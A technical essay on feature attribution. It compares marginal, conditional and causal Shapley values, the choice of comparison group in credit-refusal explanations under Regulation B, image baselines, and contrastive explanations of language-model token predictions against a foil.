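The hiring example also shows a drawback of marginal filling-in, which is that an attribution can depend on the model's output for applicants who do not exist. When the rule fixes lifting ability at 1 and draws sex from all applicants, a tenth of the draws are women who are good lifters, and this population contains none. The sex-only model outputs 0 for them, which keeps v(lifter) at 0.9 and the attribution for lifting ability at zero.

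Suppose a third model recommends anyone who is male or a good lifter. It differs from the sex-only model only on women who are good lifters, and the population has none. The marginal rule gives the third model (0.05, 0.05) and the sex-only model (0.10, 0). The conditional rule gives both models (0.05, 0.05) because it never evaluates them on a woman who is a good lifter.

Whether the marginal rule is better here depends on whether such a woman might apply one day. If she might, the company needs to know which model it has. If a combination of inputs is impossible, such as a licensed driver below the legal driving age, the difference between the models never affects a decision.

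A model's output on impossible inputs may also depend on the type of model. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, studies a case where x₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. With simple coefficients, the output is x₁ when x₁ is negative and 2x₁ when it is positive. The formula x₁ + x₁x₂ reproduces this exactly, and a decision tree with enough branches can approximate it as closely as desired. But for the impossible input x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the formula gives −2, while a tree that splits first on x₂ gives about 0, the value at the nearest point in its training data. The table shows the attributions at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where every model outputs 4 and the average output is 0.40.

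| Model | Marginal (x₁, x₂) | Conditional (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula x₁ + x₁x₂ | (3.30, 0.30) | (3.00, 0.60) |
| Tree that splits first on x₂ | (2.40, 1.20) | (3.00, 0.60) |
| Tree that never uses x₂ | (3.60, 0) | (3.00, 0.60) |

The marginal attribution for x₂ ranges from 0 to 1.20 across models that agree on every possible input. Each attribution is correct for its own model, but a reader could easily think the models treat real cases differently.

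Rozenfeld still prefers the marginal rule and treats extrapolation as a practical problem, proposing to fill in values only from cases where the combination is realistic. In French car-insurance data, a driver's bonus-malus score, which reflects past claims, depends strongly on age. Drivers over 35 mostly score close to 50, while those aged 18 to 23 tend to score close to 100. Rozenfeld therefore filled in missing features using only drivers of the same age.

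Age then had no attribution, because everyone in each comparison was the same age. Rozenfeld set age's attribution to the difference between the age group's average prediction and a common reference value, reasoning that age affects the score but not the reverse. With this new method, a score near 50 got a higher attribution for older drivers, whereas with ordinary marginal filling-in its attribution did not vary with age. The new method avoids most unrealistic inputs, but it needs a causal assumption that marginal filling-in does not.

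### The argument for conditional filling-in and its costs

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, software for conditional Shapley values. They argue that a model's output on implausible inputs has little practical relevance, so marginal attributions can mislead when features are highly dependent. They credit Aas, Jullum and Løland with first identifying this problem and providing ways to estimate the conditional values properly.

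Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and define a feature attribution as valid only if the distribution of the data supports it. Their definition rules out LIME and the usual versions of SHAP, which run the model on invented inputs. Their method, DFAX, compares how common a feature's value is among cases that received the same prediction and among cases that received other predictions.

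DFAX avoids unrealistic inputs but can still credit features that the model does not use. Of the applicants the sex-only model recommends, 56% are good lifters, while none of those it rejects are. When these shares replace DFAX's density estimates, lifting ability scores 0.56 and sex scores 1.

The conditional rule itself has three main costs. One is that it can spread a model's reliance on one feature across others. Rozenfeld derives a formula for f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, with features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

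φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the coefficients are 2 and 3 and both features equal 1, the attributions are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation ρ approaches 1, both attributions approach 2.5, and the difference between the coefficients disappears from the explanation. If β₁ is zero, x₁ still receives an attribution of (ρ/2)β₂x₁.

Another drawback of conditional attributions is that they depend on which features the user includes in the explanation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using their age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then computed conditional attributions with and without body mass index, which the model does not use. When they included body mass index, it received credit and the other features received less. In the hiring example,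 leaving lifting ability out of the explanation raises the conditional attribution for sex from 0.05 to 0.10.

This also explains a puzzling example from Sundararajan and Najmi, in which the conditional attributions for two models do not add up to the attributions for the models' sum. They compute the attributions for each model with only the feature it uses, but those for the sum with both features. If both features are included throughout, the attributions do add up.

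Chen and colleagues see a possible benefit in crediting unused features. If a bank removes a sensitive feature but its model relies on close substitutes, a conditional attribution for the removed feature could reveal that reliance. They acknowledge that checking the correlations directly would also work. A non-zero attribution is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the model treats people unfairly.

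The third problem is estimating the distribution of the unknown features for every possible set of known ones, since 20 features have more than a million such sets. Exact matching fails when data are sparse. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, learning any one measurement singles out that patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made the attributions equal in this way. Treating nearby values as matches helped, but the attributions then depended on how close values had to be to count as a match.

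Jullum and colleagues offer several alternatives, including giving more weight to similar cases, assuming a normal distribution, and training a neural network to generate the missing values. They compare these methods by the average squared difference between the model's actual output and the estimated v(S), where a lower score indicates a better estimate of the conditional value function. But nobody knows the lowest achievable score on real data, so the measure ranks the methods without showing how close the best one is to the true function. It also cannot show which rule for filling in missing inputs is better, because it takes the conditional value function as its target.

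### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the question. They recommend the marginal rule for questions about a particular model and the conditional rule for questions about relationships in the data, and they illustrate each with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the population average. The predicted log odds of default fell much more when they followed the ranking by marginal Shapley values than when they followed the ranking by conditional ones.

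The design nearly guarantees this result, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves to its average. The experiment shows that the marginal rule measures this change, but it does not show that an applicant could change one feature while the others stayed the same.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The team picked 40 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, at every position in the list. Both rankings did better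 than chance.

Crediting genes that the model does not use helps here, because the lasso may have dropped a gene that matters and kept a correlated one. But the researchers could also change the model. An elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while fitting and tuning the elastic net took seconds. The experiment therefore supports spreading credit when searching for causes, but gives less reason to do so through the filling-in rule. It also concerns rankings over many patients, and its results may not carry over to explanations of single predictions.

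A more recent experiment tested whether the choice of rule helps people make decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including the four rules in the hiring example. Thirty-seven participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of the versions or no explanation.

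No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Participants rated the product-of-marginals rule as clearest. Compared with no explanation, the conditional rule multiplied the odds of higher confidence by 1.58, but its odds ratio for accuracy was 0.99. The accuracy estimates were imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, its results don't support choosing a rule based on how confident it makes users feel.

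### Adding causal knowledge

Two other kinds of Shapley value use knowledge about how the features influence one another. Jullum and colleagues describe both.

Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The user must supply at least a partial causal order. In an example with bicycle rentals, the date comes first, then two features for the season, then four for the weather. Only 20 of the 128 possible sets of known features respect this order. The restriction shifts credit towards root causes, so season received more credit and temperature received almost none.

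Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues, keep all the feature orders but change the value function to E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Janzing and colleagues use similar notation for a different intervention. They change one entry in a program's input, which leaves the other entries alone, whereas Heskes and colleagues change the feature in the world, which can affect other features. For example, raising someone's level of education might raise their income, but editing the education field on a form would not.

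To compute causal Shapley values, a user must specify a partial causal order and, for each group of features at the same stage, whether the features share an unmeasured cause. In the first case of the hiring example, sex influences lifting ability and nothing else connects the two. Learning that the applicant is male changes their expected lifting ability to the average for men, so v(male) is 0.556 for the model that requires both features. Intervening on lifting ability would not change anyone's sex, so v(lifter) is 0.9.

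| Method and assumption | Sex-only model | Model that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, sex influences lifting ability | (0.10, 0) | (0.078, 0.422) |
| Causal, an unmeasured cause affects both | (0.10, 0) | (0.05, 0.45) |
| Asymmetric, sex comes before lifting ability | (0.10, 0) | (0.056, 0.444) |

The second row matches the marginal values because, when the features share a cause, changing one does not change the other. Under other assumptions, causal values match the conditional ones. Causal values can also be nonzero for a feature that the model never uses, if that feature influences one that the model does use. Such a value represents an indirect effect if the causal assumptions are correct.

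The choice of method can change the results considerably. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reports a simulation with a gene feature and a related feature, D. Over the whole test set, the gene feature accounts for 0.11 of the variation in the outcome with marginal values, 0.25 with conditional values and 0.48 with asymmetric values. The share for D falls from 0.66 to 0.50 to 0.26. All the features together account for 0.88 in each case, so the methods differ only in how they divide this total among the features.

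*RelShap* (2026) deals with a simpler situation, where one feature determines another, as a date of birth determines an age. For a linear model with two such features, RelShap moves half of the derived feature's marginal attribution to the feature that determines it. This requires knowing which feature is derived from the other. A database's design often records that, whereas the causal order of income, debt and employment is much harder to establish.

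### What remains after naming the rule

In the hiring example, specifying the rule for missing inputs determines the attributions exactly, because the probability table is complete and the explanation includes both features. Under the marginal rule, the attributions for the sex-only model are (0.10, 0). With real data, someone still has to estimate the attributions that the rule defines.

The main unknown in the marginal rule is an average over the population. Merrick and Taly show that this average equals the mean of the Shapley values computed against each reference case separately, which makes it easy to calculate a confidence interval. In a model of bicycle rentals, 100 random reference cases gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15, so a user could not have told whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction. The full test set gave a narrower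 interval, from 0.0 to 5.1. The user must separately choose which population to average over.

Conditional values also depend on the method used to estimate the missing features' distribution. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that, in repeated runs on a diabetes dataset with the model held fixed, pairs of runs had the same top three features 83.9% of the time with the conditional rule and 77.0% with the marginal rule. The two rules used different numbers of samples, so these rates are not directly comparable, but both rules left some disagreement. Consistent runs could also share an error if the estimated distribution is wrong. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, earlier software for conditional importance scores provides no confidence intervals known to contain the true value at their stated rate.

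Causal and asymmetric values depend on assumptions about cause and effect as well as on the sample. The hiring data are equally consistent with sex influencing lifting ability and with an unmeasured cause influencing both, but these two assumptions give different attributions for the model that needs both features. Sampling more applicants from the same population would not show which assumption is correct.

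## A refused loan: which applicants to compare with

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of annual income and uses no other feature. Someone who earns $40,000 scores 40. If the comparison group averages 50, the Shapley value of income is 40 − 50 = −10, so income counts against the applicant. If the group averages 30, the value is +10, and the same income counts in the applicant's favour. Naming the filling-in rule does not resolve the ambiguity, because the marginal and conditional rules give the same answer when there is only one feature.

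The attribution can depend on more than the group's average income. Suppose the model instead outputs 1 for incomes of at least $45,000 and 0 for lower ones, so this applicant gets 0. If everyone in the group earns $40,000, the attribution is 0. If half earn $30,000 and half earn $50,000, the average output is 0.5 and the attribution is −0.5, although the average income is still $40,000.

### How far the total moves

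With several features, the group determines what the attributions add up to. Take any one order in which the features join. The movements in the output add up to v(all) − v(none), because each step starts where the previous one ended. Shapley values average these movements over all orders, so they have the same total:

Σᵢ φᵢ(D) = f(x) − E_D[f(X)]

Here D is the comparison group and E_D[f(X)] is the model's average output for it. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Writing the equation for two groups and subtracting one from the other removes f(x):

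Σᵢ φᵢ(D₁) − Σᵢ φᵢ(D₂) = E_D₂[f(X)] − E_D₁[f(X)]

Changing the group therefore shifts the total attribution by the difference between the groups' mean predictions, a result that appears as a lemma in Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations*. In the income example, group means of 50 and 30 give totals of −10 and +10. Under the product-of-marginals rule, which shuffles the group's features, the means must be taken over the shuffled inputs.

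The lemma does not determine how the total is divided among the features. Suppose a score adds points for income and savings, and an applicant has 4 of each. One group averages 2 for income and 5 for savings, and another averages 5 for income and 2 for savings. Both groups have a mean score of 7, so the total attribution is +1 either way. Compared with the first group, the applicant gets +2 for income and −1 for savings. Compared with the second, these become −1 and +2, so both signs change.

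Pliatsika argues that the feature contributions to a student's grade would change sign if the student were compared with those who got an A+ instead of those who got an F. For a student graded between the two groups, the total of the contributions must change sign, but each feature's contribution need not. For example, if the student's essay is better organised than the average in both groups, a model that adds up points will give organisation a positive contribution in both comparisons.

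### Comparing with one applicant at a time

To calculate confidence intervals, Merrick and Taly break a comparison with a group into comparisons with its individual members. For a single reference applicant r, they build a composite input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from r. The value function is the model's output for the composite minus its output for r. They call this a single-reference game.

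For each set S, the group's value function is the average of these single-reference value functions. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of values of v, so it makes no difference whether one averages before or after computing it:

φᵢ(x, D) = average over r in D of φᵢ(x, r)

This holds for the marginal, product-of-marginals and uniform rules, each with its own way of drawing r, but not for the conditional rule.

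The decomposition shows what each kind of reference contributes. Suppose a model approves only applicants with both a sufficient income and a clean payment record, and our applicant has neither. Each feature gets −0.5 in a comparison with an accepted applicant. Each gets zero in a comparison with any refused applicant, because every mix of our applicant's features with the other's also leads to refusal. If the lender accepts 15% of applicants, each feature gets only −0.075 in a comparison with everyone, because the refused applicants add zeros to the average.

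An average can also hide comparisons that point in opposite directions. In the income example, a group split between 30 and 50 gives +10 for half the comparisons and −10 for the rest, which average to zero. Similarly, in Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but the largest attribution in more than 60% of the single comparisons.

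Merrick and Taly choose references using norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986 to describe how people judge events against alternatives that seem normal to them. According to the theory, someone who asks why something happened wants to know about "a contrast between an observation and a more normal alternative". Merrick and Taly also take from it that the normal alternative varies with the context and that people resist considering irrelevant alternatives. To explain why an essay received a B+, they suggest comparing it with those that received an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all the essays.

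Norm theory describes how people choose comparisons. It gives a reason to avoid a broad default group, since few people who ask about a refusal have the whole training set in mind. But people can differ in what they find normal. A lender used to seeing weak applications and an applicant whose friends all have loans could ask the same question with different groups in mind.

Merrick and Taly's procedure has three steps, which they call formulate, approximate and explain:

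1. Formulate a question that contrasts the case with a relevant group, such as "why did this application score 0.28 compared with those the lender accepted?"
2. Approximate the Shapley values against a sample of individual references from that group, keeping the separate results.
3. Explain the results with an average and its confidence interval, with a few typical comparisons, or with clusters of similar comparisons if the average hides too much.

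They tried clustering the references used to explain one prediction, that a person with a high level of education was unlikely to earn more than $50,000 a year. Against the whole dataset, education had an attribution of −0.01. Against a cluster with 28% of the references, it was +0.08, and against one with 2.1%, it was −0.47. The largest cluster, with 55% of the references, consisted of people with similarly low predictions, and every attribution there was close to zero.

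The clusters show that education has large effects for some applicants, even though its average effect is small. They are less useful as comparison groups because the algorithm forms them from the attributions themselves. Nobody had asked how this person differed from the 2.1%, and a different number of clusters would have produced different groups.

### The refused borrower and the missed default

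Merrick and Taly applied the procedure to a model that predicts default on Lending Club loans from five features. They assumed that the lender accepts 15% of applications, and chose a high-income borrower who would be refused because the model predicts a default risk of 0.28. A positive attribution in the table means that the feature raises the predicted risk.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
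|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Group's average prediction | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The totals differ by 0.09 and so do the groups' average predictions, as the lemma requires. The difference is too large to be sampling noise, since the widest 95% confidence interval is ±0.0007.

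Merrick and Taly warn that the comparison with all applicants would mislead people into thinking that credit score, income and debt had nothing to do with the refusal. The zeros are correct for that comparison, but the lender refuses 85% of all applicants, so an average value for a feature is no sign that the value was good enough. The number of recently opened accounts comes first in both columns, so the borrower would learn the same main reason either way, and the choice of group matters more for the secondary reasons.

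A bank investigating a mistake may need a different comparison group. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a credit model on ten features and examined a customer who had defaulted although the model's prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important feature when this customer was compared with all customers or with those who had repaid. When the customer was compared with other defaulters, income mattered less than the number of payments more than 90 days late and the share of available credit in use. The attribution for credit use also changed sign, lowering the prediction relative to the defaulters' average but raising it relative to the averages of the other two groups.

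Woźnica and colleagues recommend the comparison with defaulters here, because the bank wants to know why the model did not classify this customer as one of them. A refused applicant has a different question, for which the natural comparison group is people who got loans. That group could include everyone the lender accepted or only those who later repaid, and the lender cannot observe repayment for people it refused.

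### What US lenders have to tell applicants

US law has dealt with this choice in the context of credit scoring. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons or tell them that they have a right to receive them. The official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's text of the regulation, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, describes two ways to select reasons from a credit scoring system. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average:

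- the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score
- the average among all applicants.

The commentary does not require either method, and it accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either. Comparing an applicant with each of the two approved groups can give different reasons for the refusal, as in this invented scoring system with a pass mark of 100.

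| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 21 | 1 | 32 | 12 |
| Payment history | 30 | 42 | 12 | 35 | 5 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 28 | 3 | 24 | −1 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 85 | 101 | 16 | 105 | 20 |

A lender that gives two reasons would cite payment history and existing debt if it compared the refused applicant with applicants just above the pass mark, but income and payment history if it compared them with all applicants. Existing debt counts slightly in the applicant's favour in the second comparison. The commentary approves the method behind each notice.

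When a system adds up separate points for each factor, as this one does, each shortfall is the factor's marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed. The commentary's methods are therefore simple feature attributions with a specified comparison group. A model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so the lender has to choose an attribution method as well as a group. It is also less clear which results would count as "substantially similar", because there is no points table to compare them with.

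Under other comments, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. This would rule out citing a feature that the model never uses, even if the feature's conditional Shapley value is not zero. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. A notice can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, so the applicant may not learn the direction of a factor's effect or which group they were compared with.

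These provisions remained in place after Regulation B was amended in 2026. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the amendments took effect on July 21. They removed provisions supporting liability for policies with a disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. The CFPB's summary lists no change to the rules on reasons for refusal, and the amended text still contains both methods. A separate rule in May dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders report on small-business loans, but reporting that data is a different obligation from notifying the applicant.

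Lenders now have less guidance on how the rules apply to machine learning. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on using sample forms, both withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawals did not change the regulation or the commentary, so a lender that uses a complex model still has to give accurate reasons.

Some evidence suggests that software can supply them. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, to test such software on lending models built for the study. According to FinRegLab, the team used tools from seven companies and several open-source ones, and checked whether they gave consistent answers to the same questions about the same models. FinRegLab (2023) found that some tools can reliably identify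 the features that matter for various regulatory purposes, even in complex models. This is encouraging for lenders that have already settled on a question. But a reliable tool would still give different reasons for the two groups in the scoring example, because the correct answers differ.

### Images without a natural group

A lender choosing a baseline for integrated gradients can at least look up the applicants it accepted. The choice is harder for images. The usual baseline is a black image, which is meant to be neutral, as Merrick and Taly note. But black is also a colour, and when the baseline is black, the (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) term in the formula gives every black pixel an attribution of zero.

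Suppose a model recognises penguins from two pixels, using f = x₁ − x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The penguin's belly is white (x₁ = 1) and its back is black (x₂ = 0), so the output is 1.

| Baseline | Baseline pixels | Output for baseline | Belly | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blurred copy of the image | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
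| Average of the training images | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The black baseline gives all the credit to the belly, and the white one gives it all to the back. Requiring the model to output zero for a neutral baseline does not narrow the choice to one, because three of the four satisfy that condition. The blurred copy suits someone interested in the contrast between neighbouring pixels, but in a larger image it gives almost nothing to the inside of a uniformly coloured area, where blurring changes little. The average image reflects the data, so the explanation depends on which images someone collected. If most of them show penguins, much of what makes this one recognisable is already in the baseline.

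Testing the baselines has the same difficulty. A common test removes the pixel with the highest attribution and checks how far the output falls, but the tester has to choose a colour to replace it. If the tester chooses black, painting the belly lowers the output from 1 to 0, while painting the back changes nothing because it is already black, so the test favours the black baseline. Choosing white favours the white baseline, since the belly is already white and only painting the back lowers the output to 0. Han and colleagues' tests on life-expectancy data had a similar problem.

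One could instead average the attributions over many real images, as a group comparison averages over applicants. This avoids relying on a single colour, but someone has to choose the images. In some uses, a good comparison image already exists. For example, a doctor who wants to know why a model detected a change in a patient's lungs could use the patient's previous scan, provided the two scans line up.

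### When the use supplies the group

Pliatsika gives the medical example of a 75-year-old man with a predicted risk of dying within 15 years. If he were compared with the general population, his age would probably dominate the explanation, which would tell his doctor little. Pliatsika considers that comparison clinically irrelevant and describes comparing him with men of the same age instead. That group is a good choice because the doctor wants to find risks that are unusual for such a patient and perhaps treatable.

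The purpose of an explanation often narrows the choice of comparison group but doesn't settle it. Woźnica and colleagues use a model of footballers' market values to explain the valuation of a goalkeeper whose reflexes are rated 82. His reflexes raise his value compared with all players, raise it by less compared with all goalkeepers, and lower it compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. They recommend comparing him with goalkeepers, or only the best ones, if he wants to know how to increase his value. Pliatsika suggests that someone seeking a different outcome may need to be compared with similar people, because this points to changes they could attain. Both suggestions serve the goal of improvement, but the best goalkeepers show how far he is from the top, while similar players are a better guide to his next step.

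To learn why they fell short, a refused applicant is better compared with applicants who scored just above the pass mark than with all accepted applicants. Applicants with very high scores may have far more income than the lender requires, so including them could make an adequate income look like a reason for refusal. How far above the pass mark to look is a technical matter, and a lender could check whether the main reasons change as it widens the range.

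Deciding which characteristics the group should share with the applicant is harder, because a shared characteristic can drop out of the explanation altogether. Age disappeared when Rozenfeld compared drivers only with others of the same age. If a lender compares a woman only with other women, sex gets no attribution, even if the model deducts points from every woman. Someone checking for sex discrimination therefore has to include men in the comparison.

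Few people would object to comparing a patient with others of the same age when looking for treatable risks, but comparing a loan applicant only with others from the same neighbourhood is more contentious. A lender might do this on the grounds that local house prices affect the risk of a loan. An applicant who suspects that the lender treats the area unfairly would want a comparison with people from elsewhere. Naming the comparison group makes each set of attributions interpretable, but the lender and the applicant can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the neighbourhood should count as part of the background or as a reason for the refusal.

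## A language model's next word: which alternative to explain against

An explanation can depend on the foil (the alternative output the user has in mind) as well as the comparison group. The foil matters especially for language models because each token comes from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well after "from". When Yin and Neubig explained why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the word "dog" received credit, while "stop" received credit when the alternative was "walking".

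### Subtracting one score from another

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as likely. Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference

q(target) − q(foil)

where q is the logit and the target is the token that the model chose. They adapt three methods to this difference:

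- Contrastive gradient times input multiplies the slope of the difference by the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model.
- Contrastive erasure replaces the word's embedding with zeros and measures how much the difference falls.
- Contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute slopes, so it measures a word's influence but not its direction.

With the first two methods, a word's attribution is its contribution to the target minus its contribution to the foil. The table gives invented contributions for the "barking" example.

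| Input word | To "barking" | To "crying" | To "walking" | To "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Without a foil, "from" gets the most credit. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" gets 2 and the other words get zero. With "walking", only "stop" gets credit, and with "bark", only "from" does. These answers are consistent because they all come from the same table.

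The subtraction loses some information. "Stop" scores 2 against "walking" because it raises "barking" by 1 and lowers "walking" by 1. It would also score 2 if it raised "barking" by 2 and had no effect on "walking". Showing the two contributions separately would distinguish these cases.

### Tests on grammar and on people

To check whether a foil improves explanations, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" highly. They scored each method by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the first word in the method's ranking that rules out the foil. A score of 1 means the method always ranked such a word first. The table shows three of the results for gradient times input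 on GPT-2.

| Correct and incorrect word | Average distance to the deciding word | Random ranking | No foil | With foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many teenagers were helping *themselves/herself* | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| A sketch of lights *doesn't/don't* appear | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Phillip was lifting this *mouse/mice* | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

In the first two tests, adding a foil raised the method's score from below that of a random ranking to above it. In the third, adding the foil made the score much worse. The deciding word in that test comes immediately before the prediction, and gradient times input tends to credit the word in that position anyway, so the high score without a foil may be due more to that tendency than to grammar. Across the tests, foils generally helped more when the deciding word was farther from the prediction.

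The tests somewhat favour contrastive explanations, because Yin and Neubig chose the deciding words for their ability to separate the target from the foil. Yin and Neubig also assume that GPT-2 relies on the same words a human reader would use to determine the grammar.

The user study tested whether people could predict GPT-2's choice between two words. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 predictions, some with an explanation and some without. Yin and Neubig selected the examples so that the model was right half the time.

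| Explanation | Correct predictions | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input, no foil | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher with the foil (p = 0.050), which is weak evidence of a benefit. For erasure, the foil had a much larger effect on how often participants found the explanation useful than on how often they were right.

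### Finding a foil for a real mistake

Grammar provides an obvious foil, since the alternative to a singular verb is its plural form. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) later applied contrastive attribution to more models, using pairs such as "drink" and "drinks". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a benchmark of 29,000 examples in which the foil is always the verb form with the opposite grammatical number.

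Ordinary mistakes rarely come with such a clear alternative. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected small Qwen3 models' failures on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. They identified the first wrong token in each output and looked for a foil that would put the model back on a correct course. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1. They obtained usable pairs for 41% of the mathematics failures but only 17% to 21% of the others. On the instruction and agent tests, they excluded about two thirds of the failures because they could not find a suitable foil.

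In one usable case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction did not favour "and" over the comma in this model, though it did in a larger one. Tan and colleagues call the smallest model's failure underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern among the failures they could explain.

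Such an explanation cites something that did not happen. People often explain events this way, as Lavelle, Botterill and Lock point out in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*. The word "commas" did not prevent the comma, but neither did any other word in the request. Readers single out "commas" because they know that word should have prevented it. Two annotators labelled the patterns independently and at first agreed on only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the test. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83% of a set of coding cases.

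A precise foil can also lead to an uninformative answer. One model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. The question "why 0 rather than 1?" is clear, but attributions to the input do not show where the calculation went wrong. Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even when Tan and colleagues traced the difference through the model's layers.

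The exact choice of foil may matter less than the first example suggests. For 12 failures, Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs of tokens, and on average 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. The sample is small, and some overlap is inevitable in short prompts, but the result fits an earlier finding by Yin and Neubig, who grouped 10,000 possible foils by the explanations they produced. When the target was "he", "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. When it was "black", other colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "Italian" formed another. A user may therefore need to specify only the kind of alternative, such as another colour.

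### The theory of why-questions

The idea of a foil comes from philosophy. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that the same words can express different questions in different contexts. In his theory, a why-question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact to be explained, such as that an electrical conductor is warped.
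- The contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives, such as the conductor staying straight.
- The relevance relation specifies what kind of reason would count as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose.

Van Fraassen illustrates the effect of context with a story in which a guest asks why a tower must cast such a long shadow over a terrace. The owner replies that the shadow is long because the tower is tall, and that he chose its height in honour of Marie Antoinette. A maid says that the owner built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. The owner explains the shadow by its physical cause, while the maid explains it by its purpose.

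Under Peter Lipton's difference condition, from 1990, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a fire that needed both oxygen and a spark, where normally only the spark explains it. Oxygen was present both yesterday and today, so it doesn't explain why the fire started today rather than yesterday. Subtracting logits similarly removes the contribution of "from", which supports "barking" and "crying" equally.

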